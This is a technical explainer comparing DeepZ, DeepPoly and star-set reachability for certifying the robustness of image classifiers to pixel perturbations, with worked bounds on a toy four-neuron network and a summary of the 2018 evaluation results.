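# Certified robustness bounds for image classifiers: star-set reachability compared with DeepZ and DeepPoly

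## What a certified robustness bound is

A certified robustness bound is a perturbation size within which a neural network provably keeps the label it assigns to an image. Researchers became interested in such bounds after the discovery of adversarial examples, images that a network misclassifies after a slight, deliberately chosen change to the pixels. *AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018) shows a typical case, in which an ordinary digit classifier labelled a handwritten 0 as a 9 after a standard attack had altered the image.

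Testing can find adversarial examples but cannot show that none exists. Gehr and colleagues allowed 84 pixels in a picture of an 8 to grow brighter and counted more than 10^1154 possible images, too many to run through the network. A certificate uses a single mathematical argument to show that the whole set contains no adversarial examples. DeepZ, DeepPoly and star sets are three methods for constructing that argument, and they often certify different perturbation sizes for the same image and network.

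Robustness suits this kind of proof partly because it is easy to state. Bollig (2026) notes in *Verification of Neural Networks* that it would be extremely hard to define mathematically when a picture shows a dog, and that anyone who could do so would probably not need a neural network. Robustness only requires that small changes to the image leave the label unchanged, which can be stated without defining a dog. A certificate therefore does not show whether the original label was correct.

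### Margin, true radius and certified radius

The classifiers considered here are chains of layers. Each layer multiplies its input vector x by a weight matrix A and adds a vector b. The hidden layers then apply an activation function to every entry of the result. This function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each entry of a layer's output is called a neuron. The last layer has no ReLU and outputs one score per class, and the label is the class with the highest score.

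The image is a list of pixel values, usually scaled to run from 0 to 1. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 = 784 values per image; CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072. The perturbation may change each value independently by at most δ. The resulting region is usually called the L∞ ball of radius δ, and it is a box with 784 or 3,072 dimensions and sides of length 2δ. *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2018), which introduced DeepZ, uses the same region.

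Let c be the label of the unaltered image. The margin against a rival class j is the score of c minus the score of j. A ten-class network therefore has nine margins for each image, and the label is safe while all nine stay positive. The true robustness radius, δ*, is the size at which this first fails:

δ* = the largest value such that, for every δ below it, every image in the box of size δ has all its margins above zero.

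Computing δ* exactly is rarely practical, so a method computes a certified radius, δmax, which is the largest perturbation size for which it proves that the label cannot change. If the method is free of error, δmax ≤ δ*. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) describes the certified value as a lower bound on the smallest distortion that can fool the network. For the same image and network, the larger of two methods' certified radii is therefore tighter, because it is closer to δ*, which neither can exceed. A certified radius of 0.02 does not imply that the label changes at 0.03, because the label may stay the same there without the method being able to prove it.

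Comparisons across networks need more care, because a larger certified radius may mean that one network is more robust, or only that its structure suits the verification method better.

A successful attack gives an upper bound on δ*, because any misclassified image at distance d from the original proves that δ* ≤ d. For this reason, *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) classifies formal verification under lower bounds on robustness and adversarial testing under upper bounds. On networks small enough for an exact calculation, Weng and colleagues found that their certified values were two to three times smaller than the exact ones and more than 10,000 times faster to compute.

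### Sound and complete methods

A method is sound if it never certifies a false claim, and complete if, given enough time, it certifies every true one. All the methods compared here aim to be sound but give up completeness for speed. When an incomplete method fails to prove that a label is safe, either an adversarial example exists or the method's approximation was too coarse.

Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, give rough running times for the tools of 2021. Complete methods generally needed several hours for networks with hundreds or thousands of neurons, while incomplete methods needed at most a few minutes for networks with thousands. Urban and Miné also note that soundness proofs usually assume exact real numbers, whereas computers round. A method that is sound on paper can therefore make a false claim about the program that actually runs,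 unless its implementation accounts for rounding.

### Why the exact radius is hard to compute

All the difficulty comes from the ReLU. As the image ranges over the box, the input to a given ReLU ranges over some interval, and numbers l and u that enclose this interval are the neuron's pre-activation bounds. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU passes its input through unchanged for every image in the box. If u ≤ 0, it outputs zero for every image. In both cases it is linear over the box and adds no difficulty. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is called unstable, because the bounds allow it to be on for some images and off for others. Loose bounds therefore add to the difficulty, because they make some neurons that never switch look unstable.

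Suppose the state of every unstable neuron is fixed. A neuron with input z and output y satisfies y = z and z ≥ 0 if it is on, and y = 0 and z ≤ 0 if it is off. These conditions are linear, as are the margin and the sides of the input box, so finding the smallest margin is a linear program (LP), the problem of minimising or maximising a linear function under linear constraints. Computers solve LPs efficiently even at large sizes, but each unstable neuron doubles the number of LPs to solve, so k unstable neurons give up to 2^k.

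In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) worked with aircraft collision-avoidance networks that have 300 ReLU neurons each, which gives 2^300, or about 10^90, cases at worst. Their algorithm avoids most of these by splitting a ReLU into two cases only when it has to. Even so, according to Urban and Miné, it needed hours for these networks, and once more than two days. The networks have five inputs, while the smallest images in common use have 784.

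Urban and Miné also report that, in tests of a later exact tool, running time followed the number of unstable neurons much more closely than the total number of neurons. The number of unstable neurons grows with δ, because a bigger box widens every interval and makes more of them cross zero. Larger perturbations are therefore harder to certify, even when no perturbation in the box changes the label.

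Katz and colleagues argued that no algorithm is likely to avoid the doubling in general, because the problem is NP-complete. The problem is to decide whether a given set of inputs contains one whose output falls in a given forbidden set, such as the outputs with a negative margin. Solutions to NP-complete problems are easy to check given the right hint, and an efficient algorithm for any one of these problems would yield an efficient algorithm for all of them.

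Their proof translates a standard NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of three true-or-false statements to hold. The task is to find an assignment that satisfies every clause. In the network, each variable becomes an input equal to 0 or 1, and each clause becomes the expression 1 − ReLU(1 − (q1 + q2 + q3)), which equals 1 if any of the three statements is true and 0 if none is. The network outputs the sum of these expressions over all n clauses, which equals n exactly when the assignment satisfies the formula, so finding an input with output n solves the 3-SAT problem.

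Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, accepted the conclusion but found two faults in the proof. Inputs are real numbers, so the network must somehow rule out values such as 0.4. The extra neurons that Katz and colleagues added for this purpose do not do so. With a tolerance t, an input of 2t passes the test although it is near neither 0 nor 1 in the required sense. Sälzer and Lange substituted ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. (Katz and colleagues made a different repair in a later version.)

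The other fault is that Katz and colleagues used the offending input itself as the hint, without showing that such an input can always be written with a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead used the on/off pattern of the ReLUs as the hint and checked it by solving the resulting LP. Their version shows that the hardness comes from the ReLUs, because the problem takes only polynomial time if the number of ReLU neurons stays below a fixed limit.

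The problem remains hard even for small or simple networks. Sälzer and Lange proved hardness for networks with one hidden layer, one output and inputs confined to a box. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves it for networks only four neurons wide, where the difficulty comes from depth. Approximating the radius is also hard in the worst case. Weng and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor of about ln n of the true radius for a network of n neurons. That factor is roughly nine for 10,000 neurons. Their theorem applies to a limit on the sum of all pixel changes (the L1 norm) and does not directly cover the per-pixel limit δ. It also concerns only the worst case, so good results are still possible on particular networks, as their own factor of two to three suggests.

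### Two traditions, one procedure

The methods in this comparison come from two fields that had little to do with images. One is reachability analysis, which originated in the study of dynamical systems, whose state changes over time according to fixed laws. Maler (2014), in *Algorithmic Verification of Continuous and Hybrid Systems*, presents it as a way of extending verification from computer science to systems that obey differential equations, including "hybrid" systems that switch between modes of behaviour. The aim is to compute every state the system can reach from a set of starting states and check that none is dangerous.

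The methods for doing this scale very differently. According to *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (2025), the computation needed by simulation-based techniques and by those that solve Hamilton-Jacobi equations grows exponentially with the number of state variables, while for many techniques that propagate whole sets it grows only polynomially. Only set-based techniques are realistic for an input with 784 dimensions.

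*Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2019) applies the idea to classifiers, with layers in place of time steps. The reachable set of layer 1 is the set of all outputs that layer 1 can produce from the input set. The reachable set of layer 2 is the set of all outputs that layer 2 can produce from that, and so on to the scores. The network is safe if the final set contains no forbidden output. The exact method computes this set by splitting it in two at each unstable neuron, which again may leave up to 2^N pieces for N neurons. A faster variant keeps a single star set per layer, which is somewhat larger than the true reachable set.

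Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced abstract interpretation in program analysis in the late 1970s, as a general theory of how to approximate what a program can do. An analyser replaces each variable with a simplified description of its possible values and pushes that description through every instruction, instead of running the program on one input after another. For example, if x lies between 0 and 2, then 3x + 1 lies between 1 and 7. Urban and Miné describe how the aviation industry uses one such analyser, Astrée, to check programs of a few million lines for run-time errors.

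Urban and Miné credit the first formal verification method for neural networks to Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella, who in 2010 checked a network with three hidden neurons using a logic solver. They name AI2, the 2018 system of Gehr and colleagues, as the first to apply abstract interpretation to neural networks. It analysed convolutional networks with up to 53,000 neurons. DeepZ grew directly out of AI2, and DeepPoly belongs to the same line of work.

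The central condition in AI2 is that if S is the enclosing set before a layer, the enclosing set S′ after it must contain the layer's output for every point of S. S′ may also contain other points. Because this holds for every layer, the last set contains the scores of every image in the original box. The remaining step is to find the smallest margin in that set. A positive value certifies the label, but a negative value is inconclusive because it may come from an extra point that no perturbed image produces.

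On a neural network, over-approximate reachability and abstract interpretation are the same procedure. Both start with the box of perturbed images, pass an enclosing set through each layer, and check the margins at the output. Individual methods differ in the shape of the set and in how they handle an unstable ReLU.

### A classifier small enough to solve by hand

A network with two inputs and four hidden neurons is enough to show these ideas in numbers. Read x1 and x2 as the changes to two pixels, each between −δ and δ. The hidden neurons are

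- h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- h3 = ReLU(x1)
- h4 = ReLU(−x1)

and there are two classes, the correct one with score 1 + ½h3 + h4 and its rival with score h1 + h2. The single margin is

m = 1 − h1 − h2 + ½h3 + h4.

With no perturbation, all four neurons output 0 and m = 1. The pre-activation bounds are −2δ and 2δ for h1 and h2, and −δ and δ for h3 and h4, so all four neurons are unstable for every δ above zero. Of the 2^4 = 16 on/off patterns, only six correspond to regions of the input plane; h3 and h4, for example, can never both be positive. Inside each region the margin is linear, and finding its minimum is a small LP solvable by inspection. The sign of x1 splits the six regions into two groups of three.

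| Sign of x1 | Region | Neurons on | Margin m | Smallest m in the box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 ≥ 0 | x2 ≥ x1 | h1, h3 | 1 − ½x1 − x2 | 1 − 1.5δ, at (δ, δ) |
| x1 ≥ 0 | −x1 ≤ x2 ≤ x1 | h1, h2, h3 | 1 − 1.5x1 | 1 − 1.5δ, wherever x1 = δ |
| x1 ≥ 0 | x2 ≤ −x1 | h2, h3 | 1 − ½x1 + x2 | 1 − 1.5δ, at (δ, −δ) |
| x1 ≤ 0 | x2 ≥ −x1 | h1, h4 | 1 − 2x1 − x2 | 1 − δ, at (0, δ) |
| x1 ≤ 0 | x1 ≤ x2 ≤ −x1 | h4 | 1 − x1 | 1, wherever x1 = 0 |
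| x1 ≤ 0 | x2 ≤ x1 | h2, h4 | 1 − 2x1 + x2 | 1 − δ, at (0, −δ) |

When x1 is negative, the margin never falls below 1 − δ. When x1 is positive, it can fall to 1 − 1.5δ, for example at the corner x1 = x2 = δ, where h1 = 2δ, h2 = 0, h3 = δ and h4 = 0, so m = 1 − 2δ + ½δ. This worst-case margin stays positive as long as δ < 2/3, so the true radius of the toy classifier is 2/3. At δ = 0.7, the same corner has margin −0.05, and the label changes.

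The crudest enclosing set is a box, which records only a lower and an upper limit for each neuron. Here it gives 0 ≤ h1 ≤ 2δ and 0 ≤ h2 ≤ 2δ, and lower limits of 0 for h3 and h4. The smallest margin consistent with those limits is 1 − 2δ − 2δ + 0 + 0 = 1 − 4δ, which is positive only for δ < 1/4. The certified radius is therefore 1/4, well under half the true one. The bound is loose because the box includes combinations of neuron values that cannot occur. For h1 and h2 both to reach 2δ, x1 would have to equal 2δ, which is outside the input box, and for h3 to be 0 at the same time, x1 would have to be zero or negative. DeepZ, DeepPoly and star sets each keep some of the dependence between neurons that a box discards.

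## Computing a bound with DeepZ

DeepZ stores each neuron as a formula in a set of shared unknowns, where a box stores only two limits. The formula is an affine form,

x̂ = a0 + a1·e1 + a2·e2 + … + ap·ep.

Here a0 is the centre, and e1 to ep are noise symbols, each ranging from −1 to 1. The coefficients a1 to ap determine how much each symbol can change the neuron's value. If two neurons depend on the same pixel, their formulas share a symbol, which preserves the relationship between their values. A zonotope is the set of all combinations of values that a list of affine forms can produce.

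Two examples in Albarghouthi's *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) show the effect of sharing symbols. The values in (1 + e1, 2 + e2) have no symbol in common, so the pair fills a square centred on (1, 2). Both values in (2 + e1, 2 + e1) depend on e1 and move together, so the pair covers only the line segment from (1, 1) to (3, 3). The smallest box around that segment is the whole square between those corners. Albarghouthi traces zonotopes to a 2005 paper by Girard on hybrid systems, so they were used in reachability analysis before AI2 applied them to neural networks.

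### From the image to the first ReLU

A pixel with value p that may change by up to δ has the affine form p + δe, where e is that pixel's own noise symbol. An MNIST image therefore starts with 784 forms and 784 symbols. Together, the forms describe a zonotope that is exactly the box of perturbed images. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024), which describes another zonotope-based verifier, notes that no general algorithm turns an arbitrary set into a zonotope, and that the fallback is to enclose the set in a box first.

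Each layer then multiplies by a matrix A and adds a vector b. DeepZ applies A to the centres and to the coefficients of every noise symbol, and adds b to the centres alone. This step is exact, because a weighted sum of affine forms is another affine form. It also lets noise terms cancel. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1 and a network computes x + (−x), which is always 0. The affine forms are 0.5 + 0.5e and −0.5 − 0.5e, and their sum is 0. A box analysis adds only the ranges [0, 1] and [−1, 0], which gives [−1, 1].

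Convolutional layers need no separate treatment because convolution is affine. A convolution slides a small grid of weights across the image and computes a weighted sum at each position, and Gehr and colleagues write these sums as multiplication by one matrix. In their example, a 2 × 2 filter on a 4 × 4 image becomes a matrix with nine rows, one for each position, and 16 columns, one for each pixel. Each row holds the four filter weights in the columns of the pixels the filter covers, and zeros elsewhere. The usual normalisation of pixel values is also affine. For MNIST, Singh and colleagues subtract 0.1307 from each pixel and divide by 0.3081, so a perturbation of 0.1 becomes about 0.32 at the first layer.

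The pre-activation bounds follow directly from the coefficients. Each noise symbol can vary independently of the others, so the largest value occurs when every symbol pushes the neuron upwards, and the smallest when every symbol pushes it downwards:

u = a0 + (|a1| + … + |ap|)

l = a0 − (|a1| + … + |ap|)

These are the exact limits of the zonotope, and in the first hidden layer they are also the exact limits of the neuron. In later layers they may be wider than the neuron's, because the zonotope may contain points that no image produces.

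### Replacing an unstable ReLU

DeepZ keeps the affine form of a neuron that is always on and replaces it with 0 if the neuron is always off. Both steps are exact. An unstable neuron needs an approximation because the ReLU bends at zero and no affine form can represent the bend exactly. AI2 already had a general-purpose approximation for this case, but according to Singh and colleagues it was slow and imprecise, and their main contribution was a better one.

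Let x be the neuron's input and y its output. DeepZ encloses the graph of y against x in a parallelogram with two vertical sides, at x = l and x = u, and two sides of slope λ, where λ is between 0 and 1.

The highest possible lower edge is y = λx. It passes through the bend at the origin and lies on or below the ReLU everywhere else. The upper edge is y = λx + c, and c must be large enough for the edge to clear the graph at both ends. At x = l the ReLU equals 0, which requires c ≥ −λl. At x = u it equals u, which requires c ≥ (1 − λ)u. A line that clears both ends also clears everything between them, so c is the larger of these two numbers. The parallelogram has width u − l and vertical height c, so its area is

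- (1 − λ)·u·(u − l) when λ ≤ u/(u − l)
- λ·(−l)·(u − l) when λ ≥ u/(u − l).

The area in the upper line shrinks as λ grows, and the area in the lower line grows with λ. The minimum is therefore where they meet, at

λ = u/(u − l).

At this slope the upper edge is the chord from (l, 0) to (u, u), the height is −ul/(u − l), and the area is −ul. The output must lie somewhere between the two edges, so DeepZ writes it as the midline of the parallelogram plus a new noise symbol that covers half the height on either side:

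ŷ = λ·x̂ + μ + μ·e_new, with μ = −ul/(2(u − l)).

The formula keeps the old symbols, scaled by λ, so the output stays linked to the pixels and to the other neurons. The new symbol represents this neuron's approximation error. Later layers treat it like the pixel symbols.

*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that can serve as a numerical check, with two inputs between 0 and 1 and the output ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2). The input to the first ReLU ranges from 0 to 2, so that neuron is stable. The input to the second ranges from −1 to 1, so λ = ½ and μ = ¼. The resulting bounds on the output are 0 and 2.5, while the true range is 0 to 2. Athavale and colleagues obtain a sound but looser upper bound of 3 because they set μ to ½, the full height of the parallelogram, instead of half that height.

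Finally, DeepZ writes each margin as an affine form. The margin's lower limit is the form's centre minus the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients, and DeepZ certifies the label if all these limits are positive. Subtracting the scores' affine forms before computing any limits lets their shared symbols cancel. To estimate the certified radius of an image, a user repeats the computation at different values of δ and keeps the largest value at which DeepZ certifies the label.

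### The toy classifier with DeepZ

For the toy classifier, the input forms are x1 = δe1 and x2 = δe2. All four neurons have l = −u, so each parallelogram has slope ½ and μ = u/4.

| Neuron | Input form | u | μ | Output form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | δe1 + δe2 | 2δ | ½δ | ½δ + ½δe1 + ½δe2 + ½δe3 |
| h2 | δe1 − δe2 | 2δ | ½δ | ½δ + ½δe1 − ½δe2 + ½δe4 |
| h3 | δe1 | δ | ¼δ | ¼δ + ½δe1 + ¼δe5 |
| h4 | −δe1 | δ | ¼δ | ¼δ − ½δe1 + ¼δe6 |

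Inserting these into m = 1 − h1 − h2 + ½h3 + h4 and collecting terms gives

m = 1 − 0.625δ − 1.25δe1 − 0.5δe3 − 0.5δe4 + 0.125δe5 + 0.25δe6.

The symbol e2 cancels because h1 rises with x2 exactly as fast as h2 falls. The absolute values of the remaining coefficients add up to 2.625δ, so the worst-case margin is 1 − 0.625δ − 2.625δ = 1 − 3.25δ. This is positive for δ < 4/13, so the certified radius is 4/13, or about 0.308. The box certified 0.25, and the true radius is 0.667.

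DeepZ's gain over the box comes entirely from h1 and h2. The box allows their sum to reach 4δ, while DeepZ limits it to 3δ (the true maximum is 2δ). DeepZ does worse than the box on the remaining terms because it allows ½h3 + h4 to fall to −¼δ, even though neither neuron can be negative.

### Where the bound loses precision

DeepZ's worst case occurs at e1 = e3 = e4 = 1 and e5 = e6 = −1. The value of e2 does not matter, and setting it to 0 gives the perturbation x1 = δ, x2 = 0. The true margin there is 1 − 1.5δ, which is also the true minimum over the box, so the whole difference of 1.75δ comes from the four approximations.

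| Neuron | True value | Value in DeepZ's worst case | Loss in the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | δ | 1.5δ | 0.5δ |
| h2 | δ | 1.5δ | 0.5δ |
| h3 | δ | 0.5δ | 0.25δ |
| h4 | 0 | −0.5δ | 0.5δ |

The losses on h1 and h2 come from the chord, which DeepPoly and star sets also use. The losses on h3 and h4 come from the lower edge of the parallelogram, the line y = ½x. For h3 the input is δ, which the ReLU passes through unchanged, but the lower edge is at only ½δ. For h4 the input is −δ, so the ReLU outputs 0, but the lower edge is at −½δ.

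The conditions y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x would remove both errors. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (Debbas, Goubault and Putot, 2026) adds them to the same parallelogram, but finding the limits of the resulting set requires solving linear programs. A plain zonotope cannot include these conditions because it is always symmetric about its centre, and the region they leave is a triangle. Although the triangle is tighter, DeepZ uses the parallelogram mainly for speed, since the limits of a zonotope can be computed from a sum of absolute values without optimisation.

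DeepZ's lower edge can make it certify less than a box. Albarghouthi points out that the parallelogram has a smaller area than the box but includes negative outputs, which the box excludes, so neither contains the other. If a network's margin were 1 + h4, a box would certify every δ, while DeepZ's lower limit of 1 − ½δ would certify only δ < 2.

The slope with the smallest area is also not always the best slope for the margin. Singh and colleagues prove that λ = u/(u − l) minimises the area in the plane of one neuron's input and output, but that area does not depend on how later layers use the neuron. In the toy classifier, slope 0 for h4 doubles the area of its parallelogram but improves the worst-case margin to 1 − 2.75δ and the certified radius to 4/11, or about 0.364. Minimising the volume of the whole zonotope would take the other neurons into account, but Singh and colleagues rejected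 this because it would require too much computation.

### The 2018 evaluation

Singh and colleagues tested DeepZ on the first 100 test images of MNIST and of CIFAR-10, with a limit of ten minutes per run. For a fixed δ, they reported the percentage of images that DeepZ certified. A result of 97% at δ = 0.1 means that 97 of the 100 images have a certified radius of at least 0.1. The networks had between 610 and 88,500 hidden neurons, and none used max pooling. They trained each architecture in up to three ways: normally, on adversarial examples, or with DiffAI, which uses abstract interpretation during training to make networks easier to certify.

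"Fast and Effective Robustness Certification" compared DeepZ with AI2 and Fast-Lin on the smallest MNIST network, for δ between 0.005 and 0.03. AI2 was slower than DeepZ and certified far fewer images. DeepZ was as precise as Fast-Lin (Weng et al.) and up to 2.5 times faster. Unlike Fast-Lin, it also accounts for floating-point rounding errors.

Fast-Lin matches DeepZ's precision because it encloses an unstable ReLU between the lines λx and λ(x − l), with λ = u/(u − l), which are the two edges of DeepZ's parallelogram. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) conclude in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that the two methods give numerically identical bounds. In the toy classifier, Fast-Lin replaces h1 and h2, which lower the margin, with their upper edges, and h3 and h4, which raise it, with their lower edges. The result is 1 − 2δ − 1.25x1, whose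 minimum at x1 = δ is 1 − 3.25δ, the same bound as DeepZ's.

For the largest networks, all trained with DiffAI, the results were as follows.

| Dataset | Network | Hidden neurons | δ | Images certified | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Convolutional | 34,688 | 0.1 | 97% | 5 s |
| MNIST | Convolutional | 34,688 | 0.2 | 79% | 7 s |
| MNIST | Convolutional | 34,688 | 0.3 | 37% | 17 s |
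| MNIST | Residual | 71,650 | 0.1 | 95% | 29 s |
| MNIST | Convolutional | 88,500 | 0.1 | 97% | 133 s |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional | 62,464 | 0.006 | 50% | 39 s |

The running time rises with δ on the same network because each additional unstable neuron adds a noise symbol, and every later ReLU step takes time proportional to the number of symbols.

The 97% on a network of 88,500 neurons was a strong result for 2018, but it depends heavily on how the network was trained. Another comment in the reviews of Singh and colleagues was that networks trained to be verifiable are significantly easier to verify than others, so the figure does not show how well DeepZ would do on an ordinary network of the same size. On the fully connected CIFAR-10 networks, however, training on adversarial examples hardly increased the share of images that DeepZ could certify.

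A reviewer also asked for attacks on the same images, which would have given upper limits on the true radii. The published evaluation includes no attacks, so it is unclear how many of the 63% of images that DeepZ failed to certify at δ = 0.3 have adversarial examples.

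## Computing a bound with DeepPoly

*An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepPoly. For an unstable ReLU, DeepPoly keeps DeepZ's chord as the upper edge, but its lower edge can have a different slope. The resulting region is a triangle, which a zonotope cannot represent, so DeepPoly stores the enclosing set in another form.

### What DeepPoly stores for each neuron

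Singh and colleagues treat each hidden neuron as two variables, its value z before the ReLU and its value y after it. For every variable, DeepPoly stores

- a lower line, which is a linear expression in earlier variables that never exceeds the variable's value
- an upper line, which is a linear expression in earlier variables that never falls below it
- an interval [l, u] that contains the value.

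We call these expressions lines, even when they have several variables and describe planes. Both lines for z are the layer's weighted sum, so this step is exact. The lines for y depend only on z. For a pixel with original value p, the lower and upper lines are the constants p − δ and p + δ.

DeepZ writes every neuron in terms of noise symbols, so the formula always shows the effect of each pixel. DeepPoly bounds each neuron using only linear functions of the previous layer's neurons, so it has to work out the effect of the pixels each time it needs a bound.

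### Why there is only one lower line

The smallest convex region around an unstable ReLU is a triangle with the chord on top and two lower edges, y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z. DeepPoly keeps only one lower edge, because keeping both would create too many combinations of bounds across neurons.

Suppose a neuron in the next layer computes y1 + y2, and each term has both lower lines. The sum then has four lower bounds: 0, z1, z2 and z1 + z2. A neuron with p positive weights on unstable neurons has 2^p lower bounds. Negative weights have the same effect on its upper bounds, because subtracting a lower line gives an upper one. A neuron with 250 positive weights could have 2^250 lower bounds, or about 10^75, and each further layer would multiply that number again.

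DeepPoly uses one lower and one upper linear bound per variable, so a network of n variables has at most 2n of these constraints. Salman and colleagues point out that this restriction also makes it possible to bound the output greedily, one layer at a time, without solving a linear program.

### The ReLU step

If a neuron is always on, DeepPoly sets both lines to z, and if it is always off, it sets both to 0. For an unstable neuron, the upper line is the chord,

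y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

and the lower line is either 0 or z. DeepPoly picks whichever gives the smaller area between the two lines:

- y ≥ 0 gives an area of ½u(u − l)
- y ≥ z gives an area of ½(−l)(u − l).

DeepPoly uses 0 as the ReLU's lower bound when u ≤ −l and z when u > −l. If the interval is mostly negative, the line 0 matches the ReLU exactly over most of it. If the interval is mostly positive, the line z is the better match.

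For example, with l = −1 and u = 3, the lower bound 0 gives an area of 6 and the lower bound z gives 2, so DeepPoly uses z. DeepZ's parallelogram has area −ul, which is 3 here. The smaller of DeepPoly's two areas never exceeds DeepZ's, and the two are equal when l = −u.

The stored interval must contain every value of y that the lines allow. When the lower line is y = z, y can be as low as l, so DeepPoly stores l as the lower limit even though a ReLU never outputs a negative number. Singh and colleagues rely on this containment condition to keep the computation efficient.

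DeepPoly's choice between 0 and z as the lower line is a heuristic. Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 would be sound (Shmuel and Katz, 2026, *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*), and later methods search for better slopes.

### Back-substitution

DeepPoly computes bounds by back-substitution. To find a lower bound on a quantity, such as a neuron's input or a margin, it proceeds as follows.

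1. Write the quantity as a weighted sum of neurons in the previous layer, plus a constant.
2. Replace every neuron that has a positive weight with its lower line, and every neuron that has a negative weight with its upper line.
3. Collect terms, so that each remaining variable appears once with a single weight.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, layer by layer, until only pixels remain.
5. Set each pixel with a positive weight to its smallest value and each pixel with a negative weight to its largest.

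In symbols, if Lj and Uj are the lower and upper lines of yj, each substitution uses

v + Σ wj·yj ≥ v + Σ [max(wj, 0)·Lj + min(wj, 0)·Uj].

Every replacement can only lower the expression, so the final number is a valid lower bound. For an upper bound, the lower and upper lines are swapped.

In the last step, the expression contains only pixels, and its minimum over the box is its value at the original image minus δ times the sum of the absolute weights. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) generalizes this formula to other ways of measuring the perturbation. If δ limited the Euclidean distance between the images, for example, the square root of the sum of squared weights would replace the sum of absolute weights.

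Singh and colleagues illustrate the gain with a small network whose first hidden layer is the same as h1 and h2 in the toy classifier, with both inputs between −1 and 1. A neuron in the next layer receives h1 + h2. Each of the two can reach 2, so their intervals alone give an upper bound of 4. Back-substitution inserts the chords instead:

h1 + h2 ≤ [½(x1 + x2) + 1] + [½(x1 − x2) + 1] = x1 + 2 ≤ 3.

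Combining the terms in step 3 cancels the input x2 and gives the same bound as DeepZ for this sum.

The ReLU step needs l and u for every hidden neuron, so DeepPoly runs back-substitution from every neuron in every layer, which takes most of its time. Müller, Serre and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*, put the total on the order of n²N³ operations for n layers with N neurons each. Doubling the depth therefore takes about four times the work, and doubling the width about eight times. A user can reduce the work by stopping the substitution at an earlier layer and inserting the stored intervals there, but this often gives a looser bound. Müller and colleagues describe a version that computes a bound from the stored intervals after every substitution and keeps the tightest result.

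### Bounding the margin directly

Back-substitution could give an interval for each class score at the output, and a user could then check whether the lower bound for the correct class exceeds the upper bound for its rival. This test is sound but looser than directly bounding the margin between the two scores.

In the example network, the second hidden layer computes g1 = ReLU(h1 + h2) and g2 = ReLU(h1 − h2), and the two output scores are 1 + g1 + g2 and g2. DeepPoly's intervals are [1, 5.5] for the first score and [0, 2] for the second. Comparing these intervals gives a worst-case margin of 1 − 2 = −1, which doesn't prove that the first score is always higher.

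The margin is the difference between the scores, 1 + g1, and back-substituting it gives the interval [1, 4]. The lower end is positive, so the label is safe. Separate intervals for the two scores cannot prove this because their worst case sets g2 to 0 in one score and 2 in the other.

DeepPoly therefore adds a final layer to the network, with one output per margin, and runs back-substitution from those outputs. *TorchLean* (2026), which formalises neural networks in the proof checker Lean, describes how modern verifiers also run the backward pass for a particular objective, such as the margin.

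### The toy classifier with DeepPoly

For m = 1 − h1 − h2 + ½h3 + h4, back-substitution uses the upper lines of neurons h1 and h2, which have negative weights, and the lower lines of h3 and h4, which have positive weights.

| Neuron | Weight in m | l and u | Line that DeepPoly inserts |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | −1 | −2δ, 2δ | ½(x1 + x2) + δ |
| h2 | −1 | −2δ, 2δ | ½(x1 − x2) + δ |
| h3 | ½ | −δ, δ | 0 |
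| h4 | 1 | −δ, δ | 0 |

The substitution gives

m ≥ 1 − [½(x1 + x2) + δ] − [½(x1 − x2) + δ] = 1 − 2δ − x1,

and the minimum over the box, at x1 = δ, is 1 − 3δ. The certified radius is 1/3, or about 0.333, against 4/13 (about 0.308) for DeepZ and a true radius of 2/3.

At x1 = δ and x2 = 0, the true margin is 1 − 1.5δ, and DeepPoly's bound is 1.5δ too low. The chords on h1 and h2 account for 0.5δ each, as in DeepZ. The line 0 is exact for h4, where DeepZ lost 0.5δ. It is worse for h3, whose true value is δ, because DeepPoly loses 0.5δ there and DeepZ loses only 0.25δ. Overall, DeepPoly's bound is 0.25δ tighter than DeepZ's.

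Comparing separate score intervals would give the same 1 − 3δ on this network. Replacing both neurons in the correct class's score with 0 gives that score the constant lower bound 1, so the two scores have no shared terms to cancel.

The choice of 0 for h3 and h4 breaks a tie, because both neurons have l = −u and the two candidate regions have equal area. Singh and colleagues use the line 0 whenever u ≤ −l, which includes ties. A slightly negative bias removes the tie. If h3 were ReLU(x1 − 0.001), its bounds would be −δ − 0.001 and δ − 0.001, so u would be smaller than −l and the line 0 would give the smaller area. With such a bias on both h3 and h4, the certified radius remains 1/3.

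### CROWN

Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) arrived at nearly the same method, CROWN, in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*. CROWN bounds an unstable ReLU above by the chord and below by either 0 or z, whichever leaves the smaller area between the bounds, and substitutes backwards to the input. Müller and colleagues treat the full version of CROWN as equal to DeepPoly in precision.

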